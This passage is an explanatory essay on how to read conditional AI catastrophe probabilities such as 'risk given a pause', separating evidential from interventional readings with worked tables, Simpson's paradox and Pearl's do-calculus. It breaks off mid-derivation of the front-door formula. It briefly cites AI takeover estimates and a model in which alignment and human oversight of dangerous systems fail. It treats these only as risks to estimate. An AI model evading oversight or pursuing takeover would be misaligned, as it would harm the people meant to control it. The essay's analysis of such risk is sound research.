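# What "the risk given a pause" means: evidential and interventional readings of conditional AI catastrophe probabilities

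## What does a figure like "risk given a pause" mean?

"The risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% given a pause" states a conditional probability, which is how likely one thing is supposing another is true. A catastrophe means human extinction or a comparably irreversible loss caused by AI, and people often write its probability as P(doom). A pause is a deliberate halt or marked slowing of frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems), however it comes about. People cite such figures when arguing over whether to slow AI down. The 20% is invented, but real figures of this kind are ambiguous in the same way, because they could answer either of two questions.

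Suppose someone hears on the news that the leading AI companies have stopped training new models. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe should reflect everything she can infer from the news, including whatever frightened the companies into stopping. This is the evidential reading, P(doom | pause), where the vertical bar means "given". A legislator deciding whether to impose a pause instead needs to know how likely catastrophe is if a pause happens because she imposes it, regardless of what would otherwise have determined whether one happened. This is the interventional reading, P(doom | do(pause)).

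The two answers can differ, and both can be right. A pause might lower the risk of catastrophe, but learning that one has happened might still raise our estimate of that risk, because pauses tend to follow alarming evidence.

### Probability as a share of possible worlds

The 20% is a degree of belief, or how confident a person is given what she knows. It isn't a frequency, because nobody can repeatedly rerun the century and count the catastrophes. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay on this way of reasoning, the standard theory requires such beliefs to be consistent with one another but not to match the world.

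A conditional degree of belief works like this. Take every way the future might go that her knowledge leaves open, and weight each by how plausible she finds it. Discard the futures without a pause. P(doom | pause) is the share of the remaining weight that lies on futures with a catastrophe:

P(doom | pause) = P(doom and pause) / P(pause)

The formula doesn't include the reason for the pause. It averages the risk over all kinds of pause, whether they come from a near-disaster, a treaty or a change of government, and weights each kind by how likely she thinks it is.

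Forecasters who use simulations sometimes literally discard the trajectories that don't fit a condition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, used a model that generates many possible trajectories of AI progress. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had just estimated that the developer Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. The forecasters worked out that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, kept only the trajectories that matched this for November 2026, and checked when those produced an AI able to replace the best human researchers. The median date was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up factor of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the extra condition favoured trajectories with slower growth.

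The trajectories that passed the November filter usually had better "research taste" (roughly, skill at choosing what to investigate) in September than the group's simpler extrapolation gave. Conditioning on the November figure therefore changed the estimate for September. This can happen because learning about an event gives evidence about its causes as well as its effects. If someone had instead forced the November figure up, the forecasters would have learned nothing about September.

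### Seeing and doing

A barometer illustrates the same point without a simulation. A falling needle means a storm is likely, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not cause one.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here, air pressure has arrows to the needle and the storm, and there is no arrow between those two. Air pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate, regardless of any effect one has on the other.

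The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do( ) notation to distinguish the two cases. P(storm | needle low) is the chance of a storm when someone reads the barometer and finds the needle low. P(storm | do(needle low)) is the chance of a storm when someone sets the needle low. The notation do(X) means that X is set from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it, while everything else works as before. On the graph, one erases the arrows that point into X and keeps those that point out of it. With the arrow from air pressure to needle gone, the needle's position carries no information about the weather, and the chance of a storm is the same as on any other day.

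Unlike the needle, a pause may well affect the outcome. It might buy time for safety research, or it might let less careful developers catch up, so the graph needs an arrow from pause to catastrophe. A variable we can call the alarm, meaning whether alarming evidence about AI has appeared, takes the place of air pressure. The alarm has an arrow to the pause, because frightened governments and companies are more likely to stop. It also has an arrow to catastrophe, although there it stands in for the underlying danger that the evidence reveals.

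The November forecast is a small example. METR's estimate raised Lifland and colleagues' estimate of the danger because it led them to expect powerful automated researchers sooner, at a time when they thought companies were not on track to align such systems (to make them reliably pursue what their developers intend). The same evidence may also have raised the chance of a pause through their advocacy, since they called it "incredibly urgent," based on that forecast, to pause or substantially slow frontier development.

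P(doom | pause) therefore combines the effect of a pause with the evidence it provides, while P(doom | do(pause)) includes only the effect. The interventional figure still accounts for a possible alarm, since AI may be dangerous whether or not anyone imposes a pause. But the alarm keeps the probability it had before, because the pause is no longer a sign of it.

Consistent beliefs can still give different probabilities on the two readings. The rules of probability relate P(doom | pause) to P(doom) and P(pause), and a person whose beliefs break those rules has made a mistake. But the rules alone don't relate any of these to P(doom | do(pause)). That requires assumptions about what causes what, which the graph encodes. Cosmos Institute describes the usual next step, in which someone with coherent beliefs multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and ranks actions by the totals.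 Someone can coherently hold 20% on one reading and 10% on the other, and still has to choose which number to use in that calculation.

A third reading, the counterfactual one, is about whether things would have gone differently under a different policy, given what actually happened.

### Published figures seldom state the condition

Most commonly quoted estimates of AI catastrophe risk are not conditional on any policy. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". It also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought 10 per cent "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

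Following Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, Harford judges such figures by whether they are tied to an objective measure and have a deadline. Hubinger's 10% does fairly well, since the event is clear enough and the deadline is ten years off. But a reader still cannot tell whether the figure already allows for the chance that companies or governments slow down, or describes what happens if they carry on. The same problem affects forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Tetlock has joined in which AI systems do the forecasting. Harford reports its estimates of the chance that AI kills around a billion people as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, again with nothing about policy. A measure and a deadline are enough to score a forecaster, but advising a government also requires knowing what the forecast assumes about policy.

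Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that talk of "P(doom)" encourages people to think that AI as such has a particular chance of causing catastrophe. She thinks it would be more accurate to speak of the chance on a particular route, such as advanced AI that comes from scaling up large language models. In her view, people usually mean the risk on the current trajectory, "with some ambiguity about whether the current trajectory includes our own actions".

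Her example could itself be more precise, since developers might scale up language models under strict regulation or under none. The ambiguity matters when the person giving the probability heads an AI company or a government. It also matters whenever "our own actions" means what a whole country decides to do, which is the usual sense in policy debates. It seems harmless when a private person states a private opinion, because hardly anyone's own actions change the risk noticeably.

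### "No pause", "current trajectory" and "whatever people end up doing"

Part of the confusion is that people run together three conditions which pick out different sets of futures.

"Whatever people end up doing" is really no condition at all. It gives plain P(doom), an average over futures with and without a pause:

P(doom) = P(pause) × P(doom | pause) + P(no pause) × P(doom | no pause)

Two people can agree on the risk given a pause and the risk without one, yet report very different total risks because one expects a pause and the other does not. If someone's P(doom) is low because she is sure humanity will stop in time, her estimate depends on humanity stopping, so it gives no reason to think that stopping is unnecessary.

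*What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on estimating existential risk from AI, has a formula in which this dependence is visible. It treats catastrophe as the failure of four layers of protection, one after another:

P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that no technical barrier keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful. Each later factor is conditional on the failure of every layer before it: p₂ is the chance that nobody bans the research that would make AI so powerful, p₃ the chance that alignment fails, and p₄ the chance that oversight fails, so that people cannot detect and disable dangerous systems. A forecaster who becomes more confident that a ban is coming lowers the second factor, and with it the total, without having changed her mind about how dangerous the technology is. To get the risk given no ban, she has to divide the ban back out: P(doom | no ban) = P(doom) / P(no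 ban), since in this model there is no catastrophe unless the ban fails to come. (A ban that reliably prevents powerful AI is a good deal stronger than a pause.)

That formula uses only ordinary conditional probabilities. *What are the odds?* points out that the layers may depend on one another. The best tool for controlling AI is probably AI, so success at alignment would also provide a reliable means of oversight. This dependence is causal. The third factor, the chance that alignment fails given neither a technical barrier nor a ban, may partly reflect a different kind of dependence, since research might have gone unbanned because alignment seemed to be going well. The notation is the same in both cases, so a legislator cannot work out from the formula alone what would happen if she blocked a ban that would otherwise have passed.

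"No pause" excludes futures with a deliberate halt or slowdown and keeps all the rest, including those with strict regulation short of a pause and those in which progress stalls for technical reasons. "Current trajectory" is less precise. It is narrower than "no pause" in that it suggests laws, budgets and company practices stay roughly as they are. But it could also include a pause, if the present course includes growing public worry and politicians who respond to it. Two people who give figures for these two conditions could therefore be describing the same futures or quite different ones without noticing.

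The AI Futures Project states its condition more carefully than most. All the forecasters behind the November update expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best humans without AI. This is a forecast of a capability rather than a catastrophe, but it is explicitly conditional on no pause. Because the condition only rules out a deliberate slowdown, a chip shortage or a war could slow AI down without violating it. Their next sentence gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, with no condition of its own. If the earlier condition carries over, the range describes a world without a pause. Otherwise, the range includes some allowance for a pause, and the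 matching "no pause" figures would be higher, assuming that a pause would delay such systems.

Even the explicit condition can be read both ways. Suppose that by the end of 2027 nobody has slowed AI development. One possible explanation is that AI never became startling enough to provoke a slowdown, so on the evidential reading the condition is some evidence of slower progress and a later arrival. On the interventional reading, we imagine preventing any slowdown and estimate only how fast the work would then go, so the condition provides no such evidence.

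## When do the two readings give different numbers?

The two readings give different numbers when the causes of a pause are also evidence about the danger. An invented example shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose alarming evidence about AI has a 30% chance of appearing. The chance of a pause is 60% if the evidence appears and 5% if it doesn't. If the evidence appears, the chance of catastrophe is 30% with a pause and 50% without one. If it doesn't appear, the chance of catastrophe is 5% with a pause and 10% without one. A pause therefore lowers the risk in both cases.

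The probabilities are easier to follow as counts. Here are 4,000 equally likely futures, split in those proportions:

| | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, pause | 720 | 216 | 30% |
| Alarm, no pause | 480 | 240 | 50% |
| No alarm, pause | 140 | 7 | 5% |
| No alarm, no pause | 2,660 | 266 | 10% |

### Learning that a pause has happened

Someone who learns of a pause can discard every future without one. That leaves 860 of the 4,000:

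P(pause) = 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.215

Of those 860 futures, 720 had an alarm:

P(alarm | pause) = (0.30 × 0.60) / 0.215 = 0.837

So the news of a pause raises the chance that there has been an alarm from 30% to about 84%. The risk given a pause is an average over alarmed and calm worlds with those weights:

P(doom | pause) = 0.837 × 0.30 + 0.163 × 0.05 = 0.259

Someone who learns that no pause has happened is left with 3,140 futures, of which only 480, or 15.3%, had an alarm:

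P(doom | no pause) = 0.153 × 0.50 + 0.847 × 0.10 = 0.161

On the evidential reading, the risk is 25.9% given a pause and 16.1% given none. Before anyone knows whether there is a pause, the risk is 18.2%, because 729 of the 4,000 futures end in catastrophe. Hearing of a pause should therefore make people more worried, even though the pause itself lowers the risk.

### Imposing one

Now suppose a legislator imposes a pause in all 4,000 futures. Her decision doesn't affect the alarm, so 30% of the futures still have one:

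P(doom | do(pause)) = 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.125

If she prevents a pause in all of them, the same weights apply to the two higher risks:

P(doom | do(no pause)) = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22

This is a simple case of statistical adjustment, which means working out the risk separately for each level of the confounder and then averaging the results, weighted by how common each level is overall.

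| | Pause | No pause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential reading | 25.9% | 16.1% | 9.8 points higher with a pause |
| Interventional reading | 12.5% | 22.0% | 9.5 points lower with a pause |

Subtracting 16.1% from 25.9% misstates the effect of pausing by about 19 points. About 13 of those points arise because a pause is evidence of danger. The other 6 arise because the absence of a pause is evidence of safety, which makes the figure for carrying on too low. Correcting only the figure for a pause would leave a comparison of 12.5% with 16.1%, which implies that a pause reduces the risk by less than half as much as it really does.

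### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. An association that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are pooled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives a real case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China, yet within every age group it was higher in China. That can happen if the Italian cases were older on average, because age strongly affects survival.

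The reversal occurs because each pooled figure is an average over subgroups, and the two averages weight the subgroups differently. In the example, alarmed worlds get 84% of the weight in the figure for a pause and 15% in the figure for no pause, so the comparison is between mostly alarmed worlds with a pause and mostly calm worlds without one. The interventional figures give alarmed worlds a weight of 30% on both sides, and with equal weights a reversal is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lindley and Novick, and also Mittal, with the general theorem that a reversal can occur only if the variable that defines the subgroups is correlated with both the treatment and the outcome.

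But unequal weights alone are not enough to cause a reversal. An average must lie within the range of the numbers averaged, so P(doom | pause) is between 5% and 30%, and P(doom | no pause) is between 10% and 50%. A reversal is possible only because these ranges overlap. Suppose a pause cut the risk in alarmed worlds from 50% to 8%. P(doom | pause) would then be at most 8% and P(doom | no pause) at least 10%, however closely pauses followed alarms. So a sufficiently effective pause looks helpful on either reading, and the risk of getting the sign wrong is greatest when a pause helps moderately but leaves alarmed worlds dangerous.

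Pearl (2013) argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that the reversal surprises people because they read a statistical claim as a causal one. People don't believe that a drug could harm men and harm women but help people in general, and Pearl proves them right, provided that taking the drug doesn't change the proportions of men and women. By the same theorem, if imposing a pause lowers the risk in both alarmed and calm worlds, and doesn't change how many worlds are alarmed, it must lower the risk overall. The reversal appears only when "given a pause" means "on seeing a pause".

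Some philosophers think the surprise has less to do with causes. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, point out that it also arises with marbles, where no causal relationship is involved. The big marbles in each of two bags might have a higher ratio of red to blue than the small ones, yet the small marbles might have the higher ratio when the bags are combined. When they asked university students about the arithmetic, only 12% saw that the ratios in the parts do not determine the ratio in the whole. Whichever explanation is right, people who hear "26% given a pause, 16% without" are likely to take it as a case against pausing.

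### The same table with a different story

Splitting the futures into subgroups before comparing policies is not always correct, as the same 4,000 futures show.

Suppose we keep every number but replace "alarm" with "careless developers have taken the lead". Suppose also that a pause causes this, because the careful companies stop and the others don't, and that nothing else links the pause to the outcome. Careless developers lead in 84% of the futures with a pause and in 15% of those without one. A pause still goes with lower risk both among the futures where careless developers lead and among those where they don't. But a legislator who imposes a pause now changes how many futures fall into each group, so the pooled figures are the right ones for her. The risk is 25.9% if she imposes a pause and 16.1% if she prevents it, so the pause is harmful.

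Pearl makes this point with medical examples. Sex is fixed before a patient takes a drug, so one should compare men with men and women with women. Blood pressure after treatment may be part of how the drug works, in which case one should not group patients by it. The data can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of what affects what, which more data of the same kind cannot replace. Two people could therefore agree on every conditional probability in the table and still disagree about whether to pause, because one thinks the dangerous condition leads to pauses and the other thinks pauses lead to the dangerous condition.

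### How closely must pauses follow alarms?

In the original example a pause is twelve times as likely after an alarm as without one. A much weaker link would still distort the evidential figures. The table below keeps every other number as it was and changes only the chance of a pause after an alarm:

| Chance of a pause after an alarm | P(doom \| pause) | P(doom \| no pause) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the same as without one) | 12.5% | 22.0% |
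| 10% | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| 15% | 19.1% | 21.1% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| 60% | 25.9% | 16.1% |

The interventional risk is 12.5% with a pause and 22% without one in every row, because imposing or preventing a pause overrides whatever else would have decided it. The evidential figures match these in the first row. If an alarm triples the chance of a pause, from 5% to 15%, a pause appears to reduce the risk by only 2 percentage points, when it actually reduces it by 9.5. If the alarm quadruples the chance, the apparent benefit disappears.

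Reversals may be rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which fewer than about 3% of randomly generated tables had one. But governments don't pause at random, so that rate may not apply to pauses. The rows for 10% and 15% show a more ordinary problem, where the evidential figures have the right sign but badly understate the benefit. This error is harder to notice than a reversal because the figures don't look paradoxical.

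All this assumes that alarms make pauses more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes what many people expect, that a "warning shot" (a limited disaster) would frighten governments and companies into cooperating. It models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, in which the winner takes nearly everything. A warning shot may convince the competitors that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, but each still gets almost nothing by coming second, so the pressure to deploy first barely changes. If the competitors hold certain beliefs about their rivals, the race even speeds up.

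If the model is right, the link is weak and the top row of the table is the most accurate. If alarms speed up the race instead, the bias changes direction. Suppose the chance of a pause is 2% after an alarm and still 5% without one. Pauses would then happen mostly in worlds without an alarm, and P(doom | pause) would be 8.7%, lower than the 12.5% risk if a legislator imposed a pause.

In the model, a warning shot could still work if it were severe enough for regulators to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for the harm they cause. This exception matters because most proposals for a pause involve governments, which don't face a competitor's choice between deploying and losing. So the model is a better reason to doubt that companies will stop voluntarily than to doubt that a frightened legislature would make them. For pauses by law, it seems safer to assume that the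 link exists and that its strength is uncertain.

### When pausing is a good sign

Alarm is only one thing that might lead to a pause. Stopping a profitable and prestigious technology also takes competent institutions and some willingness to cooperate with rivals. A society with those qualities would probably handle AI better in other ways. It might test systems more carefully, punish companies that hide accidents and spend more on safety research. In that case a pause is evidence of a well-run society, and P(doom | pause) makes pausing look better than it is.

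To see this bias by itself, take a pause that does nothing at all. Say there is a 50% chance that our society is competent in this sense. A competent society has a 40% chance of pausing and a 10% chance of catastrophe, whether it pauses or not. An incompetent one has a 10% chance of pausing and a 40% chance of catastrophe, again either way. Then 80% of the futures with a pause have a competent society, against 40% of the futures without one:

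P(doom | pause) = 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.16

P(doom | no pause) = 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.28

In this example, a pause has no effect on the risk, but competence makes a pause more likely and also lowers the risk. The risk is 16% when a pause is observed and 28% when it isn't, but 25% whether someone imposes the pause or prevents it.

The evidential reading can also make a harmful pause look good. If a pause adds 2 points to the risk in either kind of society, perhaps because it helps less careful developers catch up, P(doom | pause) rises only to 18%, still well below the 28% for P(doom | no pause). But the risk is 27% if the pause is imposed and 25% if it is prevented.

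Pearl gives an example with this structure, in which half of the people who took a drug recovered, compared with 40% of those who did not. But among men the recovery rate was 60% with the drug and 70% without it, and among women it was 20% with the drug and 30% without it. The overall rate was higher among people who took the drug because men recovered more often than women, with or without it, and were more likely to take it. Of the 40 men, 30 took the drug, compared with only 10 of the 40 women. Since there were equal numbers of men and women, giving the drug to everyone would lead to a recovery rate of 40%, compared with 50% if nobody were given it.

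Estimates of AI risk that depend on how much effort people make are open to the same bias. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sets out plans for situations that range from strong commitment to almost none. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. The plans themselves would account for some of that 68-point gap. But a world that could carry out Plan A would also differ from a Plan E world in its politics, companies and international relations, and some of those differences would lower the risk even without a plan. A legislator who imposed one measure from Plan A on a Plan E world should therefore not expect the risk to fall to 7%.

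Political scientists have debated a real version of this problem. States generally comply with the treaties they sign, and von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asks whether the commitment makes them comply or whether the conditions that led them to sign would have produced the same behaviour anyway. The paper tests this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which members agree not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. If such treaties mostly screen, high compliance among signatories is little evidence of whether a reluctant state would comply if it had to sign.

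A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepts that the selection problem is real but points out that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Evidence that cooperative states are the ones that sign is therefore not evidence that signing has no effect. Likewise, showing that competent societies are the ones that pause would prove that P(doom | pause) is a biased guide to the effect of pausing, but not that pausing is useless. The reply also objects that von Stein's statistical correction relies on strong assumptions about how the data are distributed. The bias in P(doom | pause) would be hard to remove too, since the scholars disagreed about the correction even for a treaty that many states had signed, and there is no comparable record for a pause in AI development.

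Alarm and competence could easily operate together, since an international pause might need both a scare that gets governments' attention and institutions good enough to reach an agreement. The scare raises P(doom | pause) and the good institutions lower it, so without further assumptions we can't tell whether the evidential figure is higher or lower than the interventional one. Alarm probably dominates when one frightened government orders an emergency halt, while competence may well dominate when countries carefully negotiate a treaty with inspections.

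### Selection on how well the policy works

In the examples so far, the risk of catastrophe without a pause depended on some fact about the world. The readings can also differ when that risk is the same everywhere, as long as people pause only where pausing works well.

Suppose some outcome has a 5% chance without a certain law. The law would raise that chance by either 3 or 5 percentage points, and the two are equally likely. The government commissions a study that determines the size of the effect, and passes the law only if it is 5 points. Anyone who learns that the law has passed can infer that it has the larger effect, so the chance of the outcome given the law is 10%. If someone imposes the law without waiting for the study, the chance is 5% plus an average of 4 points, or 9%.

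The law does cause the outcome, and it raises the chance of that outcome on either reading, so one can't check for this bias by asking whether the policy has an effect. The size of the effect influences both whether the law passes and the outcome once it is in force.

The gap can be larger for a pause. Suppose the risk is 20% without one. A pause lowers it to 10% if inspectors can verify that everyone has stopped, but only to 18% if they can't, and the two cases are equally likely. Governments find out whether verification works and pause only if it does. P(doom | pause) is then 10%, but P(doom | do(pause)) is 14%.

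If a legislator copies the governments' caution and pauses only after a favourable report, her overall risk is 15%, because half the time the report will be unfavourable, no pause will follow, and the risk will stay at 20%. This is slightly worse than pausing regardless, since even a poorly verified pause helps a little in this example. Before she knows what the report will find, she has no policy that gives a 10% risk, because that figure applies only to futures in which verification turned out to work.

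### When the readings agree

The two readings give the same number when the factors that influence the policy provide no information about the outcome except through the policy's own effect, and no information about how large that effect will be.

Tossing a coin to decide whether to pause would meet this condition, because the result would not be evidence of how dangerous AI is, how competent the government is or how well a pause would work. A court ruling that halted development on a procedural point might nearly meet it, if judges would have ruled the same way about a harmless technology. So might a pause that followed an election fought on other issues, although that pause would still be evidence about the winners' general competence.

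The condition also holds if one half of the link is missing. In the top row of the earlier table, alarms were real signs of danger but had no influence on pauses. Alternatively, alarms could lead to pauses but be false, so that the risk is no higher after an alarm than without one. A government's decision to pause in response to such an alarm would not be evidence about how dangerous AI is.

The two readings might also give the same number by coincidence, if alarm biases the evidential figure upward by exactly as much as competence biases it downward. A small change in either bias would make the numbers differ again.

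The gap between the readings also depends on what a person already knows. Someone who has seen the alarm herself learns nothing more about it from the pause. In the original example, her risk on both readings is 30% given a pause and 50% given no pause. The readings differ again if the people deciding whether to pause know something she doesn't. For example, a company might halt training because of a private test result, and outsiders who had read every published warning would still have reason to worry more when they heard about the halt.

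## How does the do-calculus get from observing to intervening?

The interventional figures in the alarm example came from calculating the risk separately in alarmed and calm worlds, then averaging. That method was correct for the example's causal graph but would have been wrong for others. The do-calculus, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1990s, is a set of three rules for finding which calculation a given graph allows. One applies the rules to an expression containing do( ) until only ordinary conditional probabilities are left, or until it is clear that no sequence of steps can remove the do( ).

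### Deleting one factor

In a causal graph, the variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. Each variable also has a mechanism, which is whatever process determines its value from its parents and chance. The alarm example has three mechanisms, and multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of a complete future:

P(alarm, pause, doom) = P(alarm) × P(pause | alarm) × P(doom | alarm, pause)

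An action, as Pearl describes it in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994), overrules one mechanism and leaves the others alone. So do(pause) deletes the arrow from alarm to pause and sets the pause to "yes", and the middle factor drops out:

P(alarm, doom | do(pause)) = P(alarm) × P(doom | alarm, pause)

This is the truncated factorisation. In a larger graph, we multiply the probability of every variable given its parents, except the variable the action sets, and give zero probability to any future in which that variable has a value other than the one the action gives it.

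Someone who merely learns of a pause keeps the middle factor and divides everything by P(pause), which gives more weight to futures in which people are alarmed.

The graph also lets us work out the effect of combined actions. Pearl points out that the probabilities under each action alone do not determine what happens if someone takes both. With a graph, we can calculate the effect of imposing a pause and an export ban together by deleting two factors, one for each policy.

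All this assumes that the other mechanisms stay the same. An alarmed world must carry the same risk whether a legislator imposes the pause or the world pauses of its own accord, which may be false if companies evade a pause they never wanted. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) also requires that the imposed value have some chance of occurring naturally, whatever values its parents take. Someone who is certain that nobody would pause without an alarm would have to judge P(doom | pause, no alarm) directly, because calculating it from her other beliefs would mean dividing by zero.

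### Which paths carry information

The rules depend on whether one variable can be evidence about another. In a causal graph, this requires a path of arrows between them, whichever way the arrows point, and what a person already knows can open or close a path.

In the fork from air pressure to the needle and the storm, the needle is evidence about the storm, but not for someone who already knows the air pressure. Knowing the middle variable therefore blocks the path. The same is true of a chain, such as alarm → pause → time for research. The opposite is true when two arrows meet head to head, as in alarm → pause ← election. Elections and alarms may be unrelated, so the path starts out blocked. But if a pause has happened and the government has not changed, an alarm becomes more likely, because something must have led to the pause. Learning about the middle variable, or about one of its effects,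 opens this kind of path.

If the variables someone knows block every path between two others, they "d-separate" the two, and learning one gives no further evidence about the other. A back-door path from the pause, such as pause ← alarm → doom, starts with an arrow into the pause. Along these paths, a pause is evidence about the outcome but does not cause it.

### The three rules

Pearl's lecture *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives the rules in general form. Y is the outcome, Z is the variable in question, X is any variables already set, and W is any variables already observed. Each rule requires that X and W d-separate Y from Z, written Y ⫫ Z | X, W, after certain arrows are removed from the graph.

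Rule 1 is for ignoring an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y ⫫ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X

One can ignore an observation that provides no further evidence about the outcome. For example, someone who already knows the air pressure can ignore a barometer's reading.

Rule 2 is for exchanging an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if Y ⫫ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X and out of Z

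Setting a variable Z to a value and observing that it has that value give the same probability for the outcome if no back-door path from Z to the outcome is open. Deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths, on which Z is an effect of something else. If these are all blocked, any association between Z and the outcome in the original graph is causal.

Rule 3 is for ignoring an action:

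P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y ⫫ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X and into Z

One can ignore an action that makes no difference to the outcome, as pushing down a barometer's needle makes no difference to the weather. But if Z still affects something in W after the arrows into X are removed, whether directly or through other variables, the arrows into Z have to stay. Suppose someone sees a photograph of the barometer with its needle low. Normally that is a sign of a storm, but it isn't if she knows that somebody was holding the needle down. She can't ignore the push even though it had no effect on the weather, because it changes what she can infer from the photograph.

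Rule 1 is unnecessary. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2006) shows that whenever rule 1 applies, rule 2 can turn the observation into an action and rule 3 can then delete the action.

### Deriving the adjustment formula

The calculation for the alarm example now takes three steps. The first uses only ordinary probability, and splits the risk by whether there is an alarm (a stands for "alarm" or "no alarm"):

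P(doom | do(pause)) = Σₐ P(doom | do(pause), a) × P(a | do(pause))

Rule 3 simplifies the last term. Without the arrow from alarm to pause, the only path between the two is pause → doom ← alarm, which is blocked because both arrows point into doom. Imposing a pause therefore doesn't change the chance of an alarm, so P(a | do(pause)) = P(a).

Rule 2 deals with the other term. Without the arrow from pause to doom, the only path left is pause ← alarm → doom, and knowing about the alarm blocks it. So P(doom | do(pause), a) = P(doom | pause, a), and the result is:

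P(doom | do(pause)) = Σₐ P(doom | pause, a) × P(a)

This is the sum that gave 12.5%. Its usual name is back-door adjustment, since holding the alarm fixed closes the back door.

The same method covers policies that respond to events. A law might require a pause if there is an alarm and forbid one otherwise. Pearl replaces the mechanism that previously determined whether a pause happened with the law's rule. The calculation then uses the risk with a pause for worlds with an alarm, and the risk without a pause for worlds without one. In the example, the overall risk of catastrophe is 16% under this law, compared with 12.5% for always pausing and 22% for never pausing.

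### Adding a hidden cause

So far, the arrow from alarm to catastrophe has represented an underlying danger. We can make that danger a separate variable, the difficulty of alignment, which nobody observes. It has one arrow to alarm, because harder alignment leads to more frightening incidents, and another to catastrophe.

This creates a second back-door path, pause ← alarm ← difficulty → doom. The alarm is in the middle of this path too, so holding it fixed blocks both paths, and the same derivation still works. A legislator can get the right answer without estimating how hard alignment is. Pearl derives the formula for a graph of this kind, with a hidden common cause.

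It works only if difficulty influences the pause through the alarm and in no other way. Suppose instead that companies and regulators see private test results and act on them. Difficulty then has its own arrow to the pause, and the path pause ← difficulty → doom bypasses the alarm. Say that alignment is hard in half of all alarmed worlds:

| Alarmed worlds | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without one |
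|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Alignment is easy | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Together, these worlds match the alarmed worlds in the original example, with a 60% chance of a pause and a risk of 30% with a pause and 50% without one. But if a legislator imposes a pause in all of them, the risk is 25%, and if she prevents a pause in all of them, it is 60%. Adjusting for the alarm therefore underestimates the benefit of a pause in alarmed worlds, giving 20 percentage points instead of 35.

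Pearl notes that we can put limits on the answer without assuming anything about hidden causes, though the limits may be very wide. In the original example, 5.6% of futures have both a pause and a catastrophe, and imposing a pause would change nothing in those futures. The 78.5% of futures without a pause might all go well under an imposed one, or all go badly. So P(doom | do(pause)) could be anywhere from 5.6% to 84%. The graph narrows this range to 12.5%.

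### When adjusting for the alarm creates the bias

It might seem safest to adjust for everything that could matter, but this can introduce a bias where there was none.

Suppose that "alarm" means heavy press coverage of AI dangers, and that this coverage affects nothing. It appears whenever alignment is hard or there is an active campaign against AI. Campaigns and hard alignment are independent, and each has a 50% chance. A campaign raises the chance of a pause from 40% to 80%. The risk of catastrophe is 40% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy, and a pause has no effect.

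The only back-door path is pause ← campaign → coverage ← difficulty → doom. Coverage blocks this path, so the plain conditional probabilities are correct, and the risk is 25% with or without a pause. Among futures with heavy coverage, however, a pause is evidence of a campaign, which would explain the coverage, so hard alignment is less likely. Alignment is hard in 60% of these futures if there is a pause and in 80% if there isn't. Someone who adjusts for coverage will calculate a risk of 23.5% with a pause and 28% without one, and wrongly conclude that pausing reduces the risk.

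So adjusting for the alarm can be necessary, insufficient or harmful, depending on the arrows around it in the causal graph. Shpitser and Pearl give a more extreme case, in which one can calculate an effect exactly but can no longer calculate it at all after conditioning on a common effect of two other variables.

### The front door

We can sometimes calculate the effect of a pause even if a hidden cause affects both the pause and the outcome. The method relies on a mediator, a variable on the causal path from the policy to its result. Suppose a pause reduces the risk only by gaining time for safety research. The graph is then pause → time → doom, with arrows from the hidden cause, difficulty, to both the pause and doom.

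The effect of the pause on time is easy to get, because no back-door path between them is open, so P(time | do(pause)) = P(time | pause). The effect of time on doom does have an open back door, time ← pause ← difficulty → doom, but adjusting for the pause closes it. Joining the two effects gives the front-door formula, where t is whether the world gains time and p is whether there is a pause:

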